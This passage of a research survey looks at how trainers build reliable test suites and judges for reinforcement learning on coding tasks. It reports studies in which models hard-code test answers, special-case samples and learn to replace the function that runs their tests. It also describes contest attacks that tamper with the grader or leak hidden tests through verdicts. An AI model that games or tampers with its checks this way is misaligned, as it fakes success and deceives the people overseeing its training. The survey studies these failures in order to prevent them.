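| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 9.0% |

Every model had a higher success rate at breaking programs than at solving problems. This doesn't show that hacking is easier, because the two tests use different mixes of problems. Models that solve more problems also break more programs, but a model can find some faults in programs for problems it can't solve. Gemini 3 Pro Preview broke 29.7% of such programs, compared with 59.7% of the programs for problems it could solve. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a model to check a policy working on hard problems.

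Newer models do much better. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 broke 77.0% of the same 1,046 programs in one attempt, and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1%. GPT-5.5 broke 78.7% of an easier set of programs that had failed the standard tests, so the faults those tests missed were barely harder for it to find.

Slow programs remain harder to break than incorrect ones, at least for the models Xu and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning broke 66% of the programs that gave wrong answers and 42% of those that exceeded the time limit.

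These benchmarks contain only wrong programs, but a trainer has to check programs that may be correct. Deng and colleagues therefore assembled 900 correct and incorrect programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). On the harder problems, GPT-5.5 classified only about 80% of the correct programs as correct, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 68%. A trainer who relied on these judgments would withhold reward from many correct programs. Requiring an input that makes the program fail, as a contest does, would let the trainer discard false claims of error automatically.

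The cost of attacking every accepted program is falling. Xu and colleagues estimated that having a model repeatedly try to break UOJ's roughly 100,000 submissions a year would cost about $100,000, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging. Deng and colleagues trained a smaller model, ARBITER, to find counterexamples. It broke 50.7% of the harder UOJ programs, up from 31.5% before training. Counting only generated text, ARBITER costs about $0.0045 per program, compared with $0.29 for GPT-5.5.

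ARBITER also broke two USACO programs that had received full marks from the official tests. One problem asked for a list of numbers that satisfied certain minimums and maximums. The program used 0 to mean that no minimum had been set, but 0 was also a legal minimum. Given a 14-byte input that required a single number with a minimum of 0, the program answered that no such list existed. The official tests missed this bug, though a reader who notices the two meanings of 0 can easily find it.

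### What hacks leave behind

Um_nik argued in 2024 that Codeforces should drop hacking during rounds. A contest coordinator had told Um_nik that the pretests should now be the same as the final tests in every problem. If so, attackers can find only mistakes that the setters overlooked. Um_nik had done no research but thought that nearly all hacks came from a few rounds in which the setters missed a popular wrong solution. In such a round, each room has perhaps 15 programs with the same bug, and the first person to notice can gain 1,500 points, as much as the third problem is worth. Another contestant disagreed and said that most of their own recent hacks broke haphazard attempts or programs that were obviously too slow.

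One user estimates that 90% of successful hacks in open hacking rounds target hash tables and hashing. This is also an impression, but it fits the incentives, because a single prepared input can break hundreds of programs that use the same standard hash table. Many hacks may therefore represent only a few mistakes. Programs also receive uneven attention. A user complained that attackers can single out famous contestants, while an obscure program may never be read.

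UOJ offers the best evidence of how many faulty programs still pass after years of hacking, because its extra tests accumulate. Xu and colleagues drew a uniform random sample of 4,854 programs that UOJ had accepted and let GPT-OSS-120B attack each one ten times. The model broke 200, or 4.12%. By comparison, the random tests in *Who Judges the Judge* exposed fewer than one in 150 accepted AtCoder programs, though UOJ's problems are harder, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. GPT-OSS-120B was far from the best hacker in the table above, so a stronger model would presumably have broken more.

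Even with 100 tries at each of 100 faulty programs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview broke only 93. One of the other seven combined many parts of a graph into a single fraction and failed only if the denominator was a multiple of 998,244,353. Someone had broken it before, but an attacker has to understand the program's internal arithmetic to do it again.

A hack also becomes less useful when the programs change. The list containing "Aa" and "BB" catches every program that uses the multiplier 31 in the same way, but none that uses 131. If a trainer adds that list to the tests, the policy can pass by choosing a random multiplier, which fixes the fault, or by changing 31 to 131, which leaves the program open to the same attack with different strings. Both programs get a reward of 1 until someone reads the second one and attacks it again.

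## Tests written against the model's own wrong programs

People stop submitting wrong programs when a contest ends, but in reinforcement learning the policy keeps producing them, and every update changes which ones. Some trainers therefore collect wrong programs from the policy or from similar models and write tests that catch them. They may do this in rounds before training starts, or train a test writer alongside the policy.

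### Does a fixed test suite wear out?

*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the general argument for changing the tests as the policy improves:

1. Trainers want programs that do what a person intended, but they can't measure that directly. A test suite only approximates it.
2. A policy trained on the approximation learns to exploit its errors as well as to do the task, so training widens the gap between the two.
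3. If the reward stays fixed, the policy will eventually either hack it or earn nearly full reward everywhere, which leaves nothing to learn from.

The team concludes that tests and other verifiers must evolve together with the policy.

The first premise is weaker for contests than for most software, because a contest statement specifies the legal inputs and the correct outputs. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes the right function. A contest judge has an easier problem, because the number of legal inputs is finite and the judge can stop any program that exceeds the time limit.

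The second premise can hold even if the policy learns no new way to exploit the tests. Suppose that 30% of a policy's programs are correct, 10% are wrong in ways the tests miss, and the tests reject the other 60%. If training makes all accepted programs more likely in the same proportion until the policy writes no others, 75% of its programs will be correct and 25% will be wrong. The suite rejected 86% of the wrong programs at the start and rejects none of them at the end, although nobody has changed a test.

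The strongest objection to the argument follows from the same arithmetic. If the tests had missed none of the policy's wrong programs, training would have led to 100% correct programs. A suite that rejects every wrong program the policy can produce needs no further change, however strong the policy becomes. Its rewards will eventually all be 1, and training will then need harder problems, because harder tests for the same problems would have no wrong programs left to reject.

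A language model gives some small probability to almost any program, so no practical test suite rejects every wrong program it could produce. The wrong programs that matter are the ones it produces often, but training can make a rare one common. Whether this happens depends on the policy and the problems, so a trainer can check for it by occasionally looking for inputs that make a sample of accepted programs fail. If none turn up, there is little reason to replace the tests.

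The team's evidence is about a different weakness. It trained a model to repair code repositories, where the model could pass by looking up the original fix. A monitor penalised such tricks, and the team added new ones to its list as they were discovered. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model trained with the monitor solved 60.5% of tasks without triggering it, compared with 40.2% for a model trained without it. Counting every pass, the model trained without the monitor did better, at 68.8% to 61.1%. The monitor clearly changed how the model passed. However, the team used the same monitor to train and score the model, and it didn't report a run with an unchanging list, which is the comparison needed to support its central claim.

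### Four rounds of harder tests

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, strengthened their tests before training began. They collected 75,084 problems from five datasets and removed near-duplicates, which left 30,437. GPT-4.1 mini then rewrote these as harder problems, with about 20 tests each. Eight open models, including the one they would later train, each wrote eight programs per problem. The tests then went through three rounds of additions:

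1. Run all 64 programs on every test and record the results.
2. Choose the two most successful programs and three whose results differ most from one another. Show them to a test-writing model, along with their results, and ask for 20 tests likely to break at least one of the best programs.
3. Choose five programs that the existing tests barely distinguish, and ask for 20 tests that at least one of them passes and at least one fails.
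4. Discard tests that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, and most of those that give the same results as another test.

The share of programs that passed every test fell from 43.80% with the initial tests (round 0) to 31.22% after round 3. If the new tests were all correct and the problems stayed the same, about 29% of the programs that the first suite accepted were wrong. But mistaken tests also lower the pass rate, so a fall alone doesn't prove the tests improved, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge.

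Some tests may be wrong because the model that writes them also supplies the expected outputs. The 10% rule is the main protection. With 64 programs, it keeps a test only if at least seven of them pass it, which removes most tests with arbitrary wrong answers. But a wrong test stays if seven programs make the same mistake as the test writer. And if only five programs are correct, the rule discards even a perfect test that those five pass and all the others fail.

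Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the tests from each round. The scores are averages over a group of coding benchmarks.

| Tests used in training | Problems | Tests per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | | 44.8 |
| Round 0 | 18,803 | 10.8 | 46.6 |
| Round 1 | 20,867 | 20.9 | 47.2 |
| Round 2 | 21,412 | 28.4 | 48.5 |
| Round 3 | 21,642 | 35.0 | 49.0 |

Every round helped, and together the last three added more than the initial tests had. It is less clear whether targeting wrong programs caused the gains. The final dataset also had 15% more problems than the first and over three times as many tests per problem, and no run used an equally large suite of ordinary tests for comparison.

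### Near misses and contest submissions

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, started from the tests in *CodeContests+* and used reference solutions to produce the outputs. They asked the model Kimi K2 for subtly wrong programs and kept those that passed some but not all of the existing tests. Wrong programs that pass every existing test are the ones a trainer wants to catch, but this rule discards them because they look correct.

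The model then wrote tests that the reference solution should pass and at least one wrong program should fail. Zhang and colleagues grouped all the tests, old and new, by which wrong programs they broke, and drew about 40 per problem from the different groups. They trained Qwen3-32B on several versions of the tests and measured its score on LiveCodeBench:

| Tests | Score |
|---|---|
| *CodeContests+* | 65.41 |
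| Old tests only, chosen for variety | 66.91 |
| New tests added, but not chosen for variety | 66.82 |
| New tests added and chosen for variety | 67.84 |
| The same, with partial credit | 68.39 |

Choosing a more varied subset of the old tests helped about as much as writing new ones. The wrong programs helped with both, because they show which tests are redundant.

A model-written validator rejected about 30% of the generated tests for illegal inputs, but when the team inspected the accepted tests by hand, about 10% were still invalid. If each test in a suite of 40 had an independent 10% chance of being invalid, only 1.5% of suites would contain no invalid test. Invalid tests probably cluster in problems with weak validators, though, and some do no harm.

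One harmful test comes from a problem about a network of points joined by edges. The program receives each point's total distance to all the others and must work out the edge lengths, which are whole numbers of at least 1. The test has eight points in a row, and the first two totals are 32 and 28. Moving from the first point to the second brings seven points closer, including the second point itself, and takes one further away, so the total should fall by six times the length of the edge between those two points. It falls by 4, which would make the length two-thirds. No valid network has these totals, but the validator didn't check for that. The reference solution rounded down and printed 0, and the judge then rejected correct programs that handled the impossible input differently.

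Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage from bad tests by giving partial credit. A program that passes every test gets a reward of 1.1, one that passes none gets −0.1, and any other gets a tenth of the fraction of tests it passes. A correct program that fails one bad test out of 40 gets only 0.0975. That reward still helps if no rollout in the group passes every test, because the correct program will probably rank first and GRPO rescales the differences within a group.

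*CodeContests-O* used wrong programs from human contestants instead of models. GPT-5 wrote a test generator for each problem, and the researchers ran the tests on submissions known to be correct or incorrect. GPT-5 then received a list of the correct programs the tests had rejected and the wrong programs they had accepted, and revised the generator, for up to three rounds. The method is unusual in this group because it also uses correct programs as feedback, and these seem to have mattered more than the wrong ones. Over the three rounds, the true positive rate rose from 86.04% to 89.37%, and the true negative rate from 89.42% to 90.89%. The researchers measured both rates on the pool of submissions that had supplied the feedback, so the rates on unfamiliar programs may be lower.

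After training on these tests, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 34.57% of LiveCodeBench problems, up from 25.05%. Training on the largest version of *CodeContests+* brought the same model to only 29.61%. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two datasets using Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model, the advantage was 0.8 points instead of five. They also used fewer problems and about 40 tests per problem for both datasets, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the smaller gap suggests that the first result was unusually favourable.

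### Training a test writer with the policy

All these suites stay fixed once training starts. In the online version, a second model learns to write new tests for each program as the policy produces it.

The obvious reward for such a test writer, the share of its tests that the program fails, is easy to hack with wrong expected outputs. For the list 2 −3 4 1, the largest block sum is 5. A test writer that gives 6 as the expected output makes every correct program fail, so it earns full reward without finding a fault, and the policy loses reward for writing a correct program.

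*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running a reference solution on every test. A test is valid if the reference solution runs without an error, the test writer predicted its answer correctly, and the test doesn't repeat another. If only the predicted answer is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference answer before testing the program, but the test writer loses credit. For each problem, a store called the Mistake Book also keeps tests that earlier programs failed.

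Let H be the share of Mistake Book tests that a program passes, N the share of new tests it passes, and V the share of the test writer's tests that are valid. The rewards are

program = (H + N) / 2

test writer = V/2 + (1 + H − N)/4

N is an average over several new suites when scoring the program, but covers only the suite being scored when scoring the test writer. If the Mistake Book has nothing for a problem, the program's reward becomes N and the test writer's becomes V/2 + (1 − N)/2.

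Suppose a program passes 80% of the old tests. One suite of five new tests includes a wrong expected answer, but the program passes only two of the tests after correction, so the test writer gets a reward of 0.75. For another suite of five valid tests that are too easy, the writer gets 0.70. The gap is small, but GRPO compares suites written for the same program, so it still favours the harder one.

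The other danger is collusion. If a single model writes both the programs and the tests, and adds up its rewards from the two roles, its total for a problem with no old tests is

N + V/2 + (1 − N)/2 = 1/2 + V/2 + N/2

This reward is highest when the tests are valid and the program passes them all, so the model gains most by writing itself trivial tests. GRPO should weaken this incentive, since it scores test suites only against other test suites. Earlier systems of this kind prevented collusion by hiding the program from the test writer, but this also kept the writer from targeting particular faults. Wang and colleagues instead use two separate models, each with its own reward, so the test writer can read the program and gains nothing when the program passes. Their single-model baseline couldn't see its own programs, so the experiments don't measure how serious collusion would be.

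The scores below are averages over three coding benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | Fixed tests | One model in both roles | *Code-A1* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

The adaptive tests beat the fixed ones by 0.35 to 1.01 points, far less than the gain from training with either kind over no training. The fixed tests come from the KodCode dataset. According to Ruan and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote that dataset's solutions and tests, although Wang and colleagues call the fixed tests human-annotated. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how adaptive tests would do against a good contest suite.

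With the smallest model, hiding the program from the test writer lowered the score from 56.95 to 55.00, below the result with fixed tests. Removing the Mistake Book instead lowered it to 55.78. When the test writer was not rewarded for validity, the quality of its tests, measured as accuracy times mutation score, fell from 7.14 to 3.94. When it was rewarded only for validity, it ended up writing trivial tests.

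Wang and colleagues' most informative experiment for the argument in *The Verification Horizon* froze the tests. They had the trained test writer produce a fixed suite, then used it to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the beginning. The model scored 56.75, only 0.20 below the version trained with changing tests. Most of the benefit apparently came from better tests, and little from continuing to adapt them. But training lasted only 111 steps, and a longer run would give the policy more time to start making errors that a fixed suite misses.

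One example shows what the test writer learned. The task is to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. A program passed all the original tests but could report the same set twice. Before training, the test writer tried the list 0 0 0 0, which is too short to trigger the fault. After training, it tried −2 1 1 1 1 with a target of 0. The program combines the −2 with the outer two 1s, then with the inner two, and prints the same set twice.

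### Soundness first, then counterexamples

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write both programs and tests, and prevents collusion differently. Its method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), scores the model's programs only on the dataset's existing tests, so writing an easy test can't improve a program's reward.

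The test-writing role has two stages. In the first, a test earns 1 if the reference solution gives the predicted output and the test isn't copied from the problem statement. In the second, the test must also break a particular wrong program that the model wrote recently, by making it print a different output, crash or run out of time. All other tests earn 0.

The second reward would be enough in principle, but a weak model almost never earns it at the start. Every rollout then gets 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Xu, Zhang and colleagues therefore switch to it only when about 75% of the model's tests agree with the reference solution. Reaching that point took 200 steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

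They compared the full method with training in only one role. The figures are percentages of problems the smaller model solved, either in one attempt or by using tests it wrote to choose among 16 programs (32 for LiveCodeBench).

| Training | TACO, one attempt | TACO, chosen by tests | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, chosen by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.63 | 5.78 | 14.38 | 22.00 |
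| Programs only | 11.16 | 11.92 | 18.53 | 21.05 |
| Tests only | 7.85 | 15.35 | 15.95 | 23.26 |
| Both | 12.31 | 20.52 | 20.63 | 27.47 |

The largest gains came from choosing among programs. Learning to write tests also made the model slightly better at solving problems, perhaps because both require it to think about unusual cases.

These results don't show that adaptive tests make a better reward, because TCS never uses the new tests to reward programs. Its second stage also prompts for counterexamples only to programs that the existing tests already reject. If a wrong program passes all those tests, TCS treats it as correct and never prompts for a test that breaks it.

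Xu, Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how often this way of choosing fails. Let e be the share of tests whose answer contradicts the reference solution, and c the share of tests that are correct and break a given wrong program, taking the hardest program to break. If there are n candidates, at least one of them correct, and k independent tests with legal inputs, then, as long as c is larger than e,

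chance of choosing a wrong program ≤ (n − 1) × exp(−k(c − e)²/2)

Mistaken tests therefore cancel out good ones. The bound is loose, though: with 16 candidates and 16 tests, as in the TACO experiment, it falls below 100% only if c exceeds e by more than 0.58.

### Penalties and illegal inputs

Codeforces gives an attacker 100 points for a successful hack and deducts 50 for a failed one, whereas TCS gives 1 or 0. The two schemes produce identical advantages under GRPO. The Codeforces score is the TCS reward multiplied by 150, minus 50, and GRPO removes both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

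The contest penalty works because a contestant can decline to attack. These test writers have to write tests for every program they receive, so a penalty can't discourage guessing. If a test writer could decline and receive 0, the penalty would matter again, because it should then attack only when its chance of success was above one third. That option would be useful for programs that may be correct, where the test writer would otherwise have to look for a fault that may not exist.

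Contest judges also use a validator to reject illegal inputs before running anyone's program, but neither online method includes one. *Code-A1* discards an input if the reference solution crashes on it. An input larger than the problem allows can still pass this check, because a fast reference solution may be able to answer it. If a slower correct program then runs out of time, the test writer earns reward for making it fail. In TCS, such an input can mislead the test writer but can't affect a program's reward.

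UOJ, the Chinese contest site, keeps every successful hack permanently. The Mistake Book keeps a count for each test, which rises when a program fails the test and falls when one passes, and deletes the test when the count reaches zero. Deleting tests saves computation and keeps the remaining ones focused on current mistakes, but it gives less protection against old mistakes returning.

### When there is no reference solution

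The online methods, like those of Zhang and colleagues, need a reference solution to supply the right answers. Without one, they would depend on the test writer, which isn't very reliable. Even after training, the 7-billion-parameter test writer in *Code-A1* was only 36.8% accurate on a separate benchmark.

A common substitute is agreement among programs. *ACE* (2026) judges its adversarial tests by running candidate programs on them, and removes any test that every candidate fails, because such tests tend to have invalid inputs. This rule would also remove a valid test that exposed a mistake every candidate makes. *RM -RF* (2026) describes another system, CURE, in which a program writer and a test writer learn from each other's results without any correct reference code.

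Rewarding agreement between the two models can reinforce a mistake they share. Suppose both models work from the false assumption that the block with the largest sum never contains a negative number. For the list 5 −1 5, the test's expected output is 5, the usual program prints 5, and the rare program that prints the correct answer, 9, loses reward. The majority vote in *Who Judges the Judge* was safer because a contest judge had already accepted every program whose output was counted.

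Some problems, such as putting tasks in a valid order, don't need a reference solution because a checker can confirm an answer directly. For the rest, disagreement between two programs is more reliable evidence than agreement, because if they print different answers to a legal input that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. A person or a stronger model can then work out the right answer for that input, which may be as short as 5 −1 5.

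## Hidden tests and separation of the program from its judge

Better test cases are only part of what makes a contest verdict trustworthy. Contests also rely on three protections that work however good the tests are:

- Organisers keep the final tests secret, so a contestant can't write a program that recognises the tested inputs and prints stored answers.
- The judge runs each program in isolation, so the program can't read the answers or change the verdict.
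- The rules limit feedback and attempts, so a contestant can't work out the secret tests one submission at a time.

### Secret tests

Contestants see a few sample cases. Under the *Contest Rules* of the 2026 European Junior Olympiad in Informatics (EJOI), they also receive a sample grading program, but it differs from the official one. Hard-coding the sample answers therefore gains them little.

Under the IOI scientific committee's policy, a program breaks the rule against exploiting knowledge of the tests only if it would solve significantly fewer cases on an equivalent set of tests, such as one generated from a different random seed (Łącki, 2022, *ISC procedures and policies*). A contestant may deliberately submit a program that fails on a large class of valid inputs and hope that the tests include none of them, as long as the class doesn't come from the test data. For example, a contestant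 may use a method with a known weakness and bet that the organisers overlooked it, but may not write a program that checks for one particular test case.

A trainer with a test generator can make the same comparison automatically. A program that stores answers will score much worse on a fresh suite than on the original, whereas a program with an unintentional bug should fail about as many tests on both.

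Łącki writes that if the committee notices during the contest that a wrong solution is earning points because the tests are weak, this is not enough reason to change them. The committee does correct invalid tests and tests that differ from what it intended. Leaving the other weak tests in place keeps the standard stable for contestants. A trainer has no obligation to keep the standard stable for a policy and can replace a weak test at once.

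### Keeping the program away from the judge

Forišek, in *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (2006), catalogued attacks on contest systems and tried almost all of them on test installations. In one, the submitted program printed no answers but left behind a substitute for the judge's file-comparison tool. The substitute reported that every output was correct and then deleted itself, so even perfect tests would not have stopped the attack. Other attacks looked for the correct outputs or the organisers' solution, sometimes during compilation, before the program ran. Forišek recommends keeping most of this material off the machine that compiles and runs submissions.

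*Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) reports that contest submissions could read secret inputs, or even correct outputs, "surprisingly often", usually because the grading system was misconfigured.

The usual defence is a sandbox. Older sandboxes paused a program at each request to the operating system, checked the request, and then either let the program continue or stopped it. This fails when a program has several threads, because one thread can alter a request after the sandbox has checked it. Isolate, a sandbox that Mareš developed with Bernard Blackham, instead uses a Linux feature called namespaces to restrict what the program can reach. The program may open files, but it finds only those the judge has placed in the sandbox. Another Linux feature, control groups, limits the total memory of all the processes a program starts.

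Laaksonen and Talvitie (2020) use Isolate in the judge for CSES, a Finnish contest site. In its technical checklist, the IOI tells organisers to turn off swap, which lets a computer use disk space as extra memory, because swap can defeat Isolate's limits.

A sandbox doesn't protect the code that checks the answer if that code runs inside it too. Since 2010, IOI contestants have written functions that exchange data with a grader supplied by the organisers. Both parts run in one process and share memory, which Mareš calls "a very poor security boundary". Suppose a program must find a secret number with at most 20 questions, and the grader counts them. A program that can reach the grader's memory can ask a question, keep the answer and restore the old count. Past IOI graders used obscure names and a secret string in the output to prevent tampering, but some cheating attempts still succeeded.

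Mareš recommends that programs only produce output, and that the judge check it outside the sandbox after the program stops. When a task requires the program to interact with the grader, the grader should run as a separate process. Contests have been slow to adopt this. The build command that IOI 2024 published for most tasks still compiles the grader and the contestant's code into a single program, although how much this matters depends on what information the grader holds and which parts of the judging it does.

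### What a verdict gives away

A program that can read a secret input can also send information about it to its author, even if the judge shows only a verdict and some measurements. It might use more memory for a larger input, for instance, or run for longer. Mareš estimates that reported time and memory can carry about 13 bits per test. For ten tests and 50 submissions, the limits are roughly:

| Feedback on each submission | Most that 50 submissions can reveal |
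|---|---|
| One overall pass or fail | 50 bits |
| Pass or fail for each test | 500 bits |
| Time and memory for each test | 6,500 bits |

The largest figure is about 800 bytes, which is far too little to copy a test with 100,000 numbers but enough to learn the sizes of the inputs and other basic facts about them.

Forišek warns that the danger is greatest when every answer is yes or no. If the judge gives a verdict for each of ten such tests, a program that always prints Yes reveals all ten answers at once. To pass, its author then only needs a way to tell the inputs apart. If the judge gives only one verdict for all ten, there are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and 50 guesses have less than a 5% chance of including the right one.

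Contest rules limit the feedback contestants get. Contestants at IOI 2026 learn nothing about the actual test cases, their program's output or other details of its execution. IATI, an international tournament for school pupils, doesn't report time or memory use, and it limits submissions much as the IOI does.

### Where training environments differ

A training environment can lack any of these protections. The prompt may include the tests that decide the reward, or an agent may find them in its working folder. The submitted program and the tests may run in the same process, as they do with an IOI grader. The policy also gets many verdicts on the same task.

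Letting an agent run the tests itself is a bigger problem than the number of rewards it receives. An agent with that access can see the expected outputs and try again as often as time allows within a single rollout. Rewards alone reveal much less. A small experiment may give each problem only about 50 rollouts, as many submissions as the IOI allows, and an all-or-nothing reward carries at most one bit per rollout, so the policy can't reconstruct a large test suite from its rewards.

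Storing visible answers can also become a habit that the policy carries to every other task that shows its tests.

### Do hidden tests catch special-casing?

*X-Coder* inspected 700 programs that its trained model wrote for 175 LiveCodeBench problems. Sixty, or 8.6%, contained a hacking pattern: 56 stored the sample cases, and four printed a constant or a similar guess. The hidden tests rejected 59 of the 60. The remaining program also contained a correct general method, so its stored samples had no effect on the result.

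Special-casing therefore added almost nothing to the model's score, but it was common among its failures. The researchers counted 566 passing programs, which leaves 134 failures, and 44% of those contained a hacking pattern. That is a pass rate of 81%, which is puzzling because the best score they report on this benchmark is 63.4%. If the pass rate were 63.4%, about 23% of failures would contain a hacking pattern. At either rate, the model often fell back on stored samples when it couldn't solve the problem.

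Partial credit may encourage this. Suppose a training suite has 20 tests and two of them repeat the samples. Under the *X-Coder* reward, a program that stores only those two answers gets 0.5. If the other seven programs in its group compile but pass no tests, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct program would receive. *X-Coder* reports that the model gamed edge cases for partial rewards late in training, but the study inspected only the finished model, so it can't show how much of this behavior training created.

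*EvilGenie* seems to suggest the opposite. Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in folders that contained the tests and the script that ran them. They held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agents. If a program passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one, they treated it as a possible hack.

This alarm went off for 14 programs from three agents. Seven were hacks, and three were heuristics, meaning methods that work on many inputs but don't solve the problem. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. The alarm also failed to go off for some hacks and heuristics. Claude Code stored test answers on three of the clearly specified problems, but on two of them it failed even the visible tests, so the result looked like an ordinary failure. Three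 of Claude Code's heuristics passed every visible and held-out test.

The held-out tests came from the same suite as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps. A heuristic that fails one in 50 tests of a given kind has an 82% chance of passing ten more.

A language model that read the code did better. On clearly specified problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human reviewers every time, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. However, the sample contained only 12 hacks among 308 programs. The reviewers also concentrated on programs that some detector had flagged, so a hack that fooled every detector would probably have been counted as honest. Gabor and colleagues expect hacks to be harder to detect in large codebases, and *ImpossibleBench* found that models were much worse at spotting them there than in contest problems.

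The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. The *X-Coder* inspection checked whether hidden tests deny full marks to special-casing programs, and they nearly always do. In *EvilGenie*, too, no clear hack on a well-specified problem got a wrong solution past the held-out tests. But somebody has to read the code to tell whether a program that failed was a hack or just a slow or careless solution. A trainer can therefore rely on hidden tests to withhold full reward from special-casing programs, but also needs a reader to find out how often the policy tries special-casing.

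*EvilGenie* also shows that faulty judging can lead agents to special-case tests. Nine of its problems had tests that broke the problem's rules or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex stored test answers on four of these nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. On the other 145 problems, no agent did so more than 2.1% of the time. One program worked out the correct decimal answer, then used stored values to print as many digits as the tests required. A checker with a numerical tolerance would have made the stored values unnecessary.

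### A test that the program can replace

One series of experiments deliberately removed the boundary between program and judge. Qwen3-4B had to solve medium and hard problems from LeetCode. The prompt gave the name of the function that would run the tests, but didn't mention that a program could replace this function with its own version.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack this check in only 0.09% of its rollouts, or about one every four steps at 256 rollouts per step. It learned to exploit the flaw after roughly 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. When training ended at step 200, it replaced the check and passed without solving the problem on about 79% of evaluation problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the check anyway.

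GRPO gives extra weight to rare passes, which helps explain the speed. If one rollout in a group of 16 passes and the other 15 fail in the same way, the pass gets an advantage of +3.87, and on a hard problem that pass can easily be a hack.

A model trained on the same problems without the flaw hacked about 0% of the time, although its tests were no better. Confusion about the instructions may explain some of the hacking, since the rate was only about 21% in a single run where the prompt explained in more detail how the function should work. But the untrained model almost never replaced the check, so a misleading prompt can't be the whole explanation.

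### Predicting when a hack will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used the same flaw to ask whether a trainer can predict such a takeover before training starts. They defined the takeover as beginning at the first step where at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

Sampling the untrained model and counting its hacks doesn't reliably predict the onset of reward hacking. In the experiments, a model with a higher initial rate of hacks sometimes took longer to reach the onset. The same starting model also behaved differently when the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of rollouts changed. With more rollouts per problem, the onset came earlier, presumably because the model was more likely to find the hack early.

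*SimHack* therefore combines samples from the untrained model with records from about ten training runs of a smaller one. For each problem it stores the probability that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else. It then simulates training by drawing rollouts from these probabilities and updating them after each step. In simplified form, the update is

new probability ∝ α × old probability + β

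where α strengthens or weakens what the model already does on a problem, and β adds the effect of rewards on other problems. Both depend on the rollouts drawn in that step, and the simulator learns how from the smaller model's runs.

The researchers tested the simulator on eight ways of training Qwen3-4B. Its predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same kind. One of the eight had no error under either method, probably because its runs never reached the onset before training ended. Without it, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one real run took about 49, so the method starts to save compute when a trainer wants to compare several options.

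Deng, Bie and Ponomareva then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real training, these delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives, possibly because the hard problems then come together late in training, when few correct programs are left to compete with the hack.

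Delaying a hack is useful if training can finish before the hack appears, but it leaves the flaw in place. The simulator also needs examples of the hack it is predicting, so it can't detect a flaw that nobody has noticed. A trainer who has such examples can often repair the environment instead, so *SimHack* is most useful when a hack is easy to recognise but hard to prevent.

In a second environment, the prompt quoted example tests, and a program got full reward even if it passed only those examples. At first, most programs that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong solutions, and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. One program for counting the ways to colour a grid stored the three sample answers and printed 0 for every other grid. In the simulator's ranking, hacks on that problem did the most to spread hacking to other problems.

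### Failures that better test cases cannot fix

Better test cases would have helped in the second environment, but only if they had stayed out of the prompt.

When the judge rejects some valid answers, adding tests can make a correct program more likely to fail. If the program has an even chance of matching the stored output on each test, it passes one test half the time but ten tests only about once in a thousand. Such a problem needs a checker that accepts any valid answer instead of a comparison with stored output.

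New inputs also can't stop a program from replacing the check. That requires a judge the program can't reach. New inputs can't show that an agent copied a correct solution either, so the trainer has to remove existing solutions beforehand or look for copying in the record of the run.

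## Auditing and repairing test suites for software repair tasks

Coding agents also learn by repairing real software, where correctness is much harder to define. The usual format comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) and the project's code from before the fix. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to that code. According to *UTBoost* (2025), the judge runs two groups of tests on the patched code, and the patch must pass all of them. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the project's own fix, so they check the repair. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch damage to other features.

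### What carries over from contests

Unlike a contest statement, an issue is written by and for people who know the project, so it may leave much unsaid. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that maintainers write tests to check one particular change, so a correct solution may fail them. A repair task also usually has only one reference patch (the gold patch), whereas a contest may collect hundreds of accepted programs.

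One SWE-bench task is to make a diagram tool in the Pylint project show Python's type hints. The project's own fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name even though the issue never mentions it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many valid solutions therefore fail with an import error before the judge checks their behavior.

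Most contest practices still apply in some form:

| Contest practice | In repair tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution must pass | Applies unchanged |
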